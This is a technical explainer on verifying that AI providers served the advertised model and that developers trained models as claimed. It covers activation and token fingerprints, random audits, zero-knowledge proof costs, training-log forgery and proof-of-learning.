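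It can't check how the provider picked the tokens, though. At the strict threshold, it did no better than chance at spotting a wrong seed or temperature. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the advertised model over the finished text once to get valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would use up the computation the provider wanted to save. That seems too optimistic, since processing a finished text takes less computation than generating it, which is also why checking is efficient. Using Token-DiFR as well, as they recommend for critical applications, makes this trick much harder, because the tokens must also fit the seed.

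### TOPLOC and VeriLLM

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed another kind of activation fingerprint, *TOPLOC*, which they acknowledge can't detect the cheap-model trick. TOPLOC uses only the largest activations because rounding affects small ones most. When two nearly equal numbers cancel, for instance, most of what remains may be rounding error.

Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer, along with their positions. It computes the polynomial with 128 coefficients that passes through these 128 points, just as a straight line passes through two. The provider sends the coefficients and one extra number needed to decode them, which take up 258 bytes in total, compared with 262 kB for the full activations for those 32 tokens. The verifier reruns the model, finds its own 128 largest activations and compares them with the polynomial's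 values at the same positions. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of them differ in their exponent (the power of two in a floating-point number), or if the remaining digits are too far apart.

Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 such mismatches. Secretly adding instructions to the prompt caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after studying some of the same measurements, so their tests show a wide gap but don't guarantee an error rate. Karvonen and colleagues found TOPLOC's single threshold too coarse to catch quantization. Even with thresholds fitted to each model, TOPLOC needed about 0.6 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B with a strict AUC of 0.999, while Activation-DiFR needed 0.3.

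Developers used TOPLOC outside the laboratory in *INTELLECT-2*, where strangers' computers generated text for training a model and validators checked random batches of it. The computers' owners received rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones, and didn't know in advance which batches the validators would check.

A client who can run the model can use TOPLOC without trusting anyone else. Other clients must find someone to do the rerun, and *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid relying on a single trusted party for this. In its design, each machine holds a slice of the model, passes its activations to the next machine through a scheduler, and signs a Merkle root that commits it to those activations. Randomly chosen verifiers then recompute the slices and vote on the result.

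A lazy verifier could vote yes without doing the work. VeriLLM therefore requires verifiers to commit to their recomputed activations before a random draw picks a few entries for them to reveal. A program on a blockchain checks these entries, and a verifier whose entries are wrong loses a deposit. A provider that loses the vote can appeal once to a larger panel. The client has to trust that most registered verifiers are honest, but not that every small panel has an honest majority.

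VeriLLM's providers must send full activations between slices, far more data than TOPLOC's 258 bytes. There is also less evidence for VeriLLM, since Wang and colleagues tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters. When they ran it on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA graphics card, 1,240 of 3,584 activations were identical. When the NVIDIA card ran a quantized version instead, only 29 were identical.

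They put verification at about 1% of inference, using a formula that divides the number of prompt tokens by the total number of tokens. For their own speed test, with 512 prompt tokens and 128 output tokens, the formula would give 80%, but verification and blockchain steps made up 3.5% of the response time. The total extra computation also grows with the number of verifiers, even if they work in parallel.

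### Random audits of a secret model

All these methods require somebody other than the provider to have the weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for providers that keep their weights secret. The provider publishes a commitment to its full-precision model and attaches to every answer a commitment to the logits behind it. An auditor sends queries that look like any customer's, then reveals its identity after receiving an answer and demands a proof. The provider can no longer change the logits because it has already committed to them.

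The proof recomputes the answer with the committed model, forcing the model to follow the same tokens, and reports the distance between the two sets of logits. One measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one run gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30% and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest 16-bit runs, 1.7% in 8-bit runs and 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model replaced it. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a preset distance.

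Guo and colleagues set the bar for flagging very high to avoid accusing honest providers, so the test misses most individual cases of cheating. It flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from 8-bit models, and at least 42% of answers from smaller substitutes. They show that even a weak test can be enough if the auditor repeats it. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test flags 1% of the dishonest answers. A random query then exposes the provider with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. To have a 95% chance of at least one flag, the auditor needs

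N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

queries. This is the spot-check formula from before, so the number doesn't grow with the size of the service. But if the provider cheats on only 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000 queries.

The calculation treats a single flag as conclusive, but Guo and colleagues estimate that the test flags up to one honest answer in 100,000, so 3,000 queries to an honest provider would produce a false alarm about 3% of the time. They propose tolerating three flags per day. An honest provider would then almost never fail, but the chance of catching the 10% cheater in a day drops to about 35%. Repeating the audit daily for a month makes up for this. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, because a test on a few thousand requests is too small to measure such a rare event directly.

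Recording the logits reduced the provider's throughput by 1% or less, but producing the proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as inference on a graphics processor. Although Guo and colleagues advertise a method without trusted hardware, their prototype produced the proofs in a protected area of an ordinary processor, which is a form of trusted hardware. A cryptographic proof could replace the protected area, with the kind of overhead described in the previous section. The audit also depends on the provider not recognizing the auditor's queries, which it may do if the auditor always sends questions from well-known benchmarks.

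### What rounding noise can hide

Passing one of these checks is statistical evidence that the provider didn't make a substitution large enough to distinguish from rounding noise. The check requires a verifier with access to the weights, or a proof system that replaces that verifier. Smaller changes can go undetected. Ong and colleagues list minor prompt edits and slight fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as hard to detect, and found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference.

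How much a provider can change without being detected depends on which differences the verifier accepts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, unquantized, in a different software package from the reference. Its average divergence score was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 of the 4-bit version in the reference software. A verifier that accepts the second package as honest therefore has to tolerate differences as large as those from quantization, so Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main results. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, Token-DiFR could use a few thousand tokens to detect the temperature change that it missed in the table.

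Detection also depends on the choice of statistic. In another test, a simulated bug made the software choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not detect the bug, but a score that counted only rare, large divergences perfectly separated the buggy runs from the correct ones with 10,000 tokens.

A high score doesn't always mean the provider is cheating. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise and the need for a shared seed. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's fit the 8-bit model it advertised. The other three diverged more, but at least two used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could behave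 honestly only at temperature zero, so this kind of check is better at finding mistakes than fraud.

Removing the noise would avoid much of this. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which its kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) add numbers. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. In 2025, Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab showed that batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result whatever the batch size, remove much of this variation. With the same model, software and type of chip, a rerun should then match the original exactly.

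The verifier can then check whether the logits are equal and reject an answer over a single mismatch. This would detect even slight fine-tuning once it changed a logit in a sampled answer. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and every dishonest answer fails the check, 29 queries give a 95% chance of detection, which took 3,000 queries in IMMACULATE's example. Karvonen and colleagues still expect statistical tests to be necessary, because providers use several types of chip and their own software, and batch-invariant kernels don't make outputs match across these.

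## Why training is harder to verify than inference

An inference check covers one pass through fixed weights, while a training check has to cover every update that produced them. Faster provers or a larger budget would reduce the part of the added difficulty that comes from computation. The rest comes from limits on what a training record can establish, and would remain even if proofs required no computation.

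### How much more there is to prove

As a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates the gradient, takes about twice as many, so training takes about 6N operations per token. The rule leaves out some operations, notably in the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another.

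As an illustration, take a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, or 20 per weight:

training: 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (2.6 × 10^11) ≈ 2.0 × 10^22 operations

one 2,048-token pass: 2 × (1.3 × 10^10) × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10^13 operations

The training run takes about 3.8 × 10^8 times as much computation as the pass. At 15 minutes of proving per pass, one prover would need roughly 11,000 years to prove the run.

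The 15 minutes is the zkLLM developers' own figure for a model of this size. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), which builds on their code, also quotes it. The assumed token count is modest. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang quote a published total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. By the 6N rule, that is about 39 tokens per weight, which would double the estimate for the smaller model. The number of weights cancels out of the ratio, so a smaller model helps only because each pass is quicker to prove. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports 388 seconds to prove a pass of a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the same 260 billion tokens would take about 4,700 years, if that pass was also 2,048 tokens long.

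This scaling also assumes that an operation in training takes no more computation to prove than one in inference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving training would have an overhead of about 500,000 times, whereas the overhead measured for single zkLLM layers was a few hundred times. No published system has proved a run of this size, so the true overhead could be far from either figure.

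### Gradients, optimizer state and communication

Each training step, as *zkLLMPoT* puts it, adds a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update to what the prover must show. If a layer computes Y = XW in the forward pass, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, the backward pass computes two further products:

gradient for the weights = XᵀG

gradient for the layer before = GWᵀ

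(The raised T means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped.) The prover must prove three matrix products instead of one, and show that the backward pass used the same X and W as the forward pass.

The optimizer then turns the gradient g into a change in the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. Leaving out some small corrections, its update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

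v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

W ← W − η · m / (√v + c)

where β₁ and β₂ are settings slightly below 1, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Square roots and divisions are awkward in field arithmetic, and here the prover must handle one of each for all 13 billion weights at every step. An inference provider commits to its weights once. A prover of training needs fresh commitments to the weights and both averages after each update.

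Fixed-point numbers also cause more trouble in training than in inference. At a scale of 256, the smallest possible change to a weight is about 0.004, so an update of 0.0001 rounds to zero and leaves the weight unchanged. A finer scale fixes this but requires larger integers. Even then, the proof describes a fixed-point training run, while the developer's chips ran a floating-point one. A provider can avoid the equivalent problem in inference by serving the fixed-point model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the mismatch acceptable in inference but not in training, where the aim is to establish which operations the chips carried out.

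The scale of large training runs also increases the resources needed to verify them. Llama 3.1 was trained on 16,384 graphics processors, which had to exchange partial results and add them up during every step. A full account of the run would include these messages, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found no existing proof system that models them. One copy of Llama 3.1's weights takes up about 810 GB, so saving the weights at 100 steps would take 81 TB, and saving them at every step of a million-step run would take 810 petabytes.

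### Rounding errors that feed back

Suppose two honest runs use the same batches, but rounding has left a small difference e(t) in one weight. After the next update, the difference is approximately

e(t+1) ≈ (1 − ηh) · e(t) + r(t)

where r(t) is new rounding error and h is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weight changes. In the one-weight model from the first section, h = 1 and η = 0.5, so each step halves the old difference. *The Measure of Deception* proves a broader result of this kind. If the loss is bowl-shaped (strongly convex) and the steps are small enough, a small disturbance to an early gradient does not grow.

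A neural network's loss curves downward in some directions, and training amplifies small differences between two runs along those directions. Where the curvature h is −1 and the learning rate η is 0.01, the difference grows by 1% per step. A discrepancy of 10^-8 becomes 0.0002 after 1,000 steps and more than 4 after 2,000. This calculation assumes constant curvature, which fails before differences get that large, but by then the two runs have separated. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a post on the cleverhans machine-learning security blog, describes how runs with the same starting weights and batch order can end with vastly different weights on different graphics processors.

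Comparing the final weights after a complete rerun is therefore a poor test unless the arithmetic matches exactly. A verifier does better by restarting from the recorded weights at each step, so that errors can't build up. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how large the error is when this is done. They recorded training runs of four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights, then recomputed every step ten times and took the largest distance from the recorded weights. For LeNet, a small network that learns to read the handwritten digits in a collection called MNIST, the errors were of these sizes:

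| Software setting | Same type of GPU | Different type of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10^-8 | 10^-7 |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10^-6 |

The deterministic setting removed the error between runs on matching hardware but increased it between runs on different hardware. A verifier who tests only their own card might set the tolerance at 10^-8 and then reject an honest developer who used another card. Lower precision increases the error further. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large training runs, LeNet's error reached 6.6 × 10^-5.

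Drift is an engineering problem, since it disappears if both parties' chips round and add in exactly the same way. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) takes this approach. Drift helps the verifier in one situation, when someone steals a finished model and claims to have trained it. The thief must invent a sequence of updates that ends at exactly those weights, and small errors along the way make this difficult. Drift doesn't create the same difficulty for a developer who did train the model, because they already have a valid sequence and may only want to change a few entries.

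### More than one possible history

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, by Thudi and colleagues, explains how a developer could fake the deletion history described in the first section. The developer keeps every checkpoint in the log and replaces only the batches that contained the record to be deleted. The altered log passes if, for every step,

‖W(t+1) − U(W(t), B′(t))‖ ≤ ε

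where U is the update rule, B′(t) is the replacement batch and ε is the verifier's tolerance. The final weights don't change at all.

Suitable replacements exist because each update is an average over a batch, and averages of large samples resemble one another. Let μ be the average update over all possible examples and σ² the total variance of the update from a single example. For a random batch of b examples, Chebyshev's inequality gives

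P(‖update − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

If two batches both give updates within ε of μ, those updates are within 2ε of each other. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, a batch of 10,000 examples gives an update outside this range at most 1% of the time, so two independent batches give updates within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time. Thudi and colleagues extend the argument to every step of a finite run. They conclude that, for any tolerance above zero, some datasets can be replaced by others that share no examples with them. The theorem applies only if the developer can choose the batch size and draw new data indefinitely. The batches also become enormous as the tolerance shrinks. With σ² = 1, the same guarantee at ε = 10^-6 would take 10^14 examples per batch.

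A developer can do better than the theorem by searching:

1. Draw a pool of examples that excludes the unwanted record.
2. Form many candidate batches from the pool.
3. Calculate the update from each one.
4. Keep the batch whose update is closest to the recorded one.

The developer repeats this for every step that used the record, typically once per pass through the dataset. On MNIST, with batches of 1,000, Thudi and colleagues got errors of around 10^-6. Even a pool of 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the dataset, gave errors below 10^-4.

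*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, by Kong and colleagues, applies the idea to disputes over membership inference, a test used to guess from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. A developer accused on the basis of such a test can answer with a training log in which the record never appears. Reusing replacement batches across records made the search for them about a thousand times more efficient. Kong and colleagues produced acceptable logs for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method failed for outliers because other records couldn't reproduce their effect on the weights.

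Kong and colleagues conclude that an accuser can't "go to court" with such a test alone. But the result weakens the developer's evidence just as much. If nearly any record can be removed from a log after training, a log without a particular record is weak evidence that the developer never used that record.

### What exact equality changes

All of these replacements rely on the verifier accepting a small error. In reply, Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues examined whether a different set of examples could produce exactly the same weights, in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). They gave conditions that a verifier can check efficiently at a given checkpoint, and proved that no such replacement is possible where the conditions hold. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including ones that the earlier methods had classed as forgeable. They traced the disagreement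 to differing definitions of forgery, and found that small errors grow during training into clear differences between the final models. In a talk on the work, Baluta proposed the test as a way to settle copyright disputes "beyond reasonable doubt".

That depends on the verifier having the developer's seeds, software and hardware. Suliman and colleagues agree that errors vanish under those conditions, and think zero tolerance may be necessary for high-stakes uses such as medical models. They consider it unrealistic as a general rule because the original hardware is often unavailable.

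Baluta and colleagues' analysis covers the known attacks, which choose replacement examples from the developer's remaining data, but a forger could invent new examples instead. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that two different single examples can't give the same gradient. Roughly, this is because the gradient for a first-layer weight equals the input value times the gradient for the unit's bias (a constant added to its total), so dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient recovers the input.

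Averaging over a batch removes this protection. With d numbers per example, b examples and d₁ units in the first hidden layer, infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same gradient whenever

d·b > d₁(d + b)

The left side is the number of values the forger can change, and the right side is the number of equations those values must satisfy. For MNIST images, where d = 784, a batch of 32 and a layer of 8 units give the forger 25,088 values to change and 6,528 equations to satisfy. Replacing 1 and 3 with 2 and 2 in the first section worked for the same reason, since the forger had two values to choose and one average to match.

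The altered images usually contain values that no real pixel can have, so a verifier can reject them. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a valid batch, and conjecture that none exists. Exact forging therefore hasn't been ruled out, but so far it is not a practical threat to realistic models.

A verifier that tolerates some error may accept a forgery if its error is no larger than the numerical noise in honest recomputation. Suliman and colleagues found that replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than this noise in the 32-bit and 16-bit (float16) formats, but only about 100 times larger in bfloat16. When they replaced only one example in a batch of 100 in bfloat16, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the noise. This worked best for examples the model had already learned well, because their gradients are small, and it worked badly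 early in training. The forger also has to replace the example every time it appears.

These results suggest that a well-calibrated verifier would usually catch the known attacks on small models, but they give less reason to think it would detect the deletion of one record from a large bfloat16 run. *The Measure of Deception* suggests also looking for unusual examples, since a random example is very unlikely to match a given gradient. This check may expose invented data, but it wouldn't catch a forger who builds replacement batches from ordinary records.

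### Proving that nothing else was used

A training log gives a verifier more evidence than the final weights do, but proving that a run never used a particular data record is still harder than proving that it did. The developer can prove use by identifying one step that used the record and showing that the run continued from that step to the final weights, whereas proving that the record was never used requires accounting for every example in every step.

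The log must also start from trustworthy initial weights. Suliman and colleagues say that a valid log shows which data trained the model "and no other", provided the initial weights were random. Weights that look random may not be, and 13 billion freely chosen numbers can store a lot of earlier learning. Requiring a standard random generator with a published seed mostly prevents this. A developer could still try a million seeds and keep the one it likes best, but this gives it only about 20 bits of choice.

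The developer's control over batches creates a different loophole. Thudi and colleagues describe earlier research in which an attacker could slow learning, stop it or teach the model behaviour that wasn't in the dataset, by changing only the order of the training data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) considers a developer who picks batches of permitted records because their gradients resemble those of deleted ones. If the developer trains on those batches, the proof of the arithmetic and the training log will both be correct, but the model will keep some of the deleted records' influence. *zkUnlearner* proposes defences against two known ways of choosing such batches, but these may not work against new ones.

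It can also be unclear what counts as the same data. Thudi and colleagues ask what should happen if two people supply identical records and one of them asks for deletion. The developer can truthfully say that the model was trained on the remaining copy. A log can also prove that a particular file of a novel was absent from a dataset, even if the dataset contained long quotations from the novel or a close paraphrase of it.

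Faster proofs would not remove these difficulties. Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors can check only whether a developer used a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. In practice, somebody has to restrict the developer's choices before training starts, for example by fixing the data, the starting weights and the rule for drawing batches.

### Once, slowly and by sample

Training has advantages for the verifier too. A developer trains a model once, while an inference service may need a proof for every answer. By the estimate above, a service that handles a million 2,048-token passes a day would need as much proving in about a year as the training run. Customers expect answers within seconds, but a regulator could wait weeks for a training proof.

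If the developer commits to the weights and optimizer state after every step, different machines can prove different steps in parallel. With 10,000 provers, the 11,000 years of work would take about 13 months. That would still be extremely expensive, so sampling matters more than parallel proving.

Suppose each batch in the example has a million tokens. Training then takes 260,000 steps, and proving each step takes about 15 days on one prover. Proving 300 randomly chosen steps would take about 12.5 years on one prover, or 46 days on 100. If 1% of the steps in the log were false, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one false step.

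Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking a sample of training steps. The developer would publish Merkle roots of intermediate results during training, and the auditor would reveal which steps to check only after the record was frozen. Nobody has built this system, but they estimate that a deployable prototype would take about three years and that the system would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, not counting the proofs themselves.

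Like any spot check, sampling remains weak evidence for exclusion claims. If only 26 of the 260,000 steps were false, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 97% of the time.

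## Proof of learning: training logs checked by partial replay

A developer who keeps records during training can offer them as evidence, and a verifier can repeat part of the run to check them. In 2020, Berghoff described partial checks between checkpoints as a defence against tampering. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a similar record to show who had done the work of training, and gave the idea its name.

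Proof of learning has two intended uses. In an ownership dispute, two parties hold the same weights, perhaps because one stole the file, and both claim to have trained the model. The true owner is the prover, and a court or similar body is the verifier. In outsourced training, a model owner spreads the work over other people's computers, which may return wrong updates because of hardware faults or deliberate tampering. Each worker is a prover, and the model owner is the verifier.

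For both uses, the scheme should satisfy two conditions on average:

cost of verification ≤ cost of training

cost of forgery ≥ cost of training

The second condition concerns only forged logs that take fewer resources to produce than honest training. Jia and colleagues set aside other forgeries because a thief who uses as many resources as the owner did has gained nothing by stealing the weights.

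The threat model assumes the thief knows the final weights, the architecture, the optimizer, the other settings and the whole training dataset. The thief doesn't know the starting weights, the order of the batches or the random seeds. These determine the intermediate weights, which therefore act as the owner's secret.

### What the log contains

The log has four parts:

1. Checkpoints: the weights after every k steps.
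2. Batch indices: the list of examples used in each step.
3. Data hashes: a commitment to the contents of each batch.
4. Settings: the architecture, optimizer, loss function and learning rate, including any changes to them during the run.

The developer trains exactly as before and only has to save these records, which is an advantage over methods that require a different training procedure. Most developers already save checkpoints in case the run crashes.

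The developer then encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it and a thief cannot copy it, and signs it with its own private key. Finally, it timestamps the log or publishes it in a public ledger. The timestamp prevents a thief from claiming to have filed the log first. Since it only establishes who filed first, the developer should file before anyone else can obtain the weights.

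A developer with private data can publish the hashes and withhold the data until a dispute arises. The verifier then asks for the batches it needs and checks them against the hashes. This prevents the developer from inventing a convenient batch after learning which steps the verifier will check.

### How the verifier checks it

The verifier decrypts the log, confirms the signature and examines the starting weights. It then does the following for each epoch, which is one full pass through the training data:

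1. It measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next.
2. It picks the Q intervals with the largest distances.
3. For each of these, it checks the data against the hashes, loads the earlier checkpoint W(t) and repeats the k training steps.
4. It compares its own result, W′(t+k), with the recorded checkpoint and accepts the interval if

‖W′(t+k) − W(t+k)‖ ≤ δ

A single failure is enough to reject the log. The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between honest runs. Jia and colleagues say the verifier should calibrate δ in advance for the model, data, hardware and checkpoint interval. Alternatively, they say, the law could specify an acceptable range.

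#### The starting weights

Checking the starting weights stops a thief from passing off the stolen model as a lucky starting point. Developers usually draw starting weights from a standard distribution, such as a normal distribution centred on zero. The log names the distribution, and the verifier uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to see whether each layer fits it. The test calculates

D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

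where Fₙ(x) is the share of the layer's weights that are at most x, F(x) is the share that the distribution predicts, and the maximum is over all values of x. If D is too large for chance to explain, the log fails.

Jia and colleagues tried this on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 (about 270,000 weights) trained on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories instead of ten. At least one layer failed the test after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20 and one step for ResNet-50. At that point the models were about 10.5% and 1.1% accurate, barely better than guessing, so the test can detect even very brief earlier training.

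The test checks the spread of values in a layer but not their arrangement, so it gives weaker evidence than a published seed would. It can also reject honest developers. At the 1% significance level that Jia and colleagues used, an honest developer's network with 20 independent layers would fail in at least one layer about 18% of the time. A stricter level for each layer would fix this, and Jia and colleagues mention the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests.

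Many developers start from an existing model instead of random weights. The log must then come with an earlier log for that model, which may in turn require an earlier one. This chain of proofs ends at a model that somebody trained from random weights. If the verifier accepts the logs with probabilities P₀, P₁ and so on, it accepts the whole chain with probability

P₀ × P₁ × … × P_R

If each honest log has a 99% chance of passing, a chain of ten logs passes only about 90% of the time. The verifier can reduce its work by keeping a list of logs it has already accepted.

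#### Why check the largest updates?

Honest updates tend to be small because large steps can overshoot and make the model worse. A log that joins an unrelated training run to a stolen model contains an abrupt jump. When Jia and colleagues built such logs, the jump was far larger than any honest update, and checking only the largest update in each epoch was enough to find it. With 390 steps per epoch, checking one random step per epoch would have found it with probability 1/390.

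### What a log costs

Suppose the run has E epochs of S steps, and a checkpoint takes up |W| of storage. Then

log size = (E · S / k) · |W|

steps replayed = E · Q · k

share of the data the verifier sees = 1 − (1 − Q·k/S)^E

The last formula assumes that the developer shuffles the data before each epoch. Each example then has a Q·k/S chance per epoch of falling in a checked interval, and it stays hidden only if this doesn't happen in any of the E epochs.

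Take a run with 10 epochs of 1,000 steps, a 2 GB checkpoint every 100 steps and Q = 1. The log has 100 checkpoints and takes up 200 GB. The verifier replays 1,000 of the 10,000 steps, or 10%, and sees an expected 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% of the data. Changing the checkpoint interval gives these results:

| Checkpoint interval | Log size | Steps replayed | Data seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2,000 GB | 1% | 10% |
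| 100 steps | 200 GB | 10% | 65% |
| 1,000 steps | 20 GB | 100% | 100% |

Frequent checkpoints take more storage but reduce the verifier's work. With the common practice of one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch has only one interval, so the verifier has to replay the whole run.

The formula for log size counts only the weights. A developer who uses Adam also has to save its two running averages, or the verifier can't resume training from a checkpoint. If these have the same precision as the weights, the 200 GB log grows to 600 GB. Jia and colleagues halve the storage by saving 32-bit weights in a 16-bit format, which they say introduces little error.

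Choosing the intervals with the largest updates increases the data the developer has to send, because the verifier needs every checkpoint to find them. If the verifier instead chose ten intervals at random, the developer could commit to all the checkpoints by hash and then send only the two at the ends of each interval, at most 40 GB in the example.

A verifier can also see a large share of the data while replaying very little of the run. In a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, checking one step per epoch replays only 0.26% of the training but exposes about 40% of the examples. This is a serious drawback for a developer with confidential data. Jia and colleagues suggest a protocol that would let the two parties replay the steps jointly without revealing the data, but it would add computation.

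### How closely can a verifier reproduce a run?

Jia and colleagues trained both networks for 200 epochs and repeated the runs with the same starting weights and batches. They divided the errors by the distance between two models with the same architecture and dataset but different starting weights and batches. On this scale, an error of 1 means that the rerun is no closer to the original than a model trained separately on the same data would be.

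A full rerun of ResNet-20 had an error of 0.955, meaning that it ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained network. When the verifier instead restarted from the recorded weights at each step, the largest error was about 0.001.

Deterministic software reduced the error of the full rerun to 0.569 for ResNet-20, but it didn't produce a similar improvement for ResNet-50. It also slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. Restarting from one checkpoint per epoch reproduced ResNet-20 more closely, with no change to training.

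These results support the basic design. Short replays kept the error for honest logs far below the distance between unrelated models, so a verifier could set a tolerance between the two. But to be useful, the tolerance also has to exclude forged logs.

The security argument was weaker. A thief could try to forge a log by working backwards from the final weights, finding earlier weights that would lead to the later ones. Jia and colleagues found that this took at least ten times as much computation as training, and the resulting starting weights failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They conjectured that numerical methods for reversing training always take at least as much computation as training, but they couldn't prove it, and a thief might use some other method.

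### Three assumptions behind the scheme

A year later, several of the scheme's inventors took part in a more critical analysis. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, identified three assumptions that the scheme needs:

- Reproducibility: a verifier who repeats an honest step gets the recorded result, up to a small error with a usable bound.
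- Representativeness: if the checked updates are valid, the unchecked ones are too.
- Cheapness: knowing the final weights doesn't give anyone a cheaper way to produce a valid log than honest training.

Fang and colleagues assume that the thief has the final weights and knows δ, Q and the rule for choosing updates. They found practical attacks on the first two assumptions but none on the third.

#### Reproducibility: can the verifier bound the noise?

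Without a bound on honest noise, the verifier can't distinguish a rounding difference from a false update. The original scheme treated the noise as equally large throughout training and used a fixed δ. That value must be high enough for the noisiest honest step, so it may be much too high for other steps.

This assumption failed in its original form. Fang and colleagues forged logs for both networks that passed with a fixed tolerance of 0.008, measured on the same scale as the errors above, even though the verifier replayed every update. The forgeries required no training, and each recorded interval took at most as much computation as one forward pass.

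Fang and colleagues also examined whether a better tolerance exists. Suppose the verifier wants to accept 99% of honest results for a particular step. If the noise has a continuous distribution, the acceptance rate rises smoothly from 0% towards 100% as the verifier raises the tolerance from zero, so there is a smallest tolerance that reaches 99%. Similarly, if the verifier knows how forgeries are distributed, there is a largest tolerance that keeps their acceptance rate below a chosen limit.

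To meet both targets, the verifier needs a tolerance large enough to accept the required share of honest results and small enough to reject the required share of forgeries. No such tolerance exists if, for example, the first target requires at least 0.004 and the second requires at most 0.002.

The verifier can't use these results to calculate the right tolerance, which depends on the weights, settings, software and chips. Fang and colleagues leave open how to construct the best tolerance and whether a forger could still get past it.

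#### Representativeness: do checked updates speak for unchecked ones?

Partial replay saves work only if the verifier can draw conclusions about steps it doesn't repeat. Fang and colleagues call a set of updates representative if it contains an invalid update whenever the log does. Checking such a set would show whether the whole log is valid.

The Q largest updates aren't representative in this sense. In Fang and colleagues' test with Q = 5, the verifier selected five valid updates per epoch and missed all the invalid ones. A prover who knows the selection rule can influence which updates the verifier selects.

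Jia and colleagues had anticipated this weakness and suggested a larger Q, some random checks, or periodic tests of the model's performance. Random checks would help against a log of mostly false updates, but they would usually miss a single one, which is why Jia and colleagues introduced the rule. A verifier could combine the rule with random checks, though a forger might then use a few false updates whose size doesn't stand out. Random checks also need a well-chosen tolerance, since a false update can pass replay if the tolerance is too loose.

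Nobody has shown how to choose a representative set of updates smaller than the whole log. Fang and colleagues argue that the choice would have to consider how updates depend on one another, rather than the size of each one separately. Researchers would need to know which updates are necessary to reach the final weights, and they don't yet understand deep network training well enough to determine that.

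#### Cheapness: do the final weights provide a shortcut?

Even a verifier that replays every step with a perfectly set tolerance can be confident only that the log describes a valid training run, not that the log's holder trained the model first. The same weights can have more than one valid training history. If a thief could construct another one from the final weights with little computation, the log would no longer settle an ownership dispute.

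The assumption is therefore that, for any method of producing a valid log from the final weights W(T) and the dataset,

average cost of that method ≥ average cost of honest training

It matters less for outsourced training when the worker doesn't already have a finished model. A worker who has one, perhaps from an earlier customer, could try to charge for it again.

The experiments support this assumption but don't prove it. The weights of two independently trained copies of ResNet-20 were about 71.5 apart, while the length of each weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) was about 55.5. So even a thief who uses the same architecture, data and optimizer is very unlikely to arrive at the owner's weights by chance.

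Fang and colleagues then tried to steer new training runs towards the stolen weights. They measured how each training example changed the distance to those weights, at the start and after 200 epochs, and none reduced it. Invented data and an altered optimizer also failed to produce a valid log, even with as much computation as honest training.

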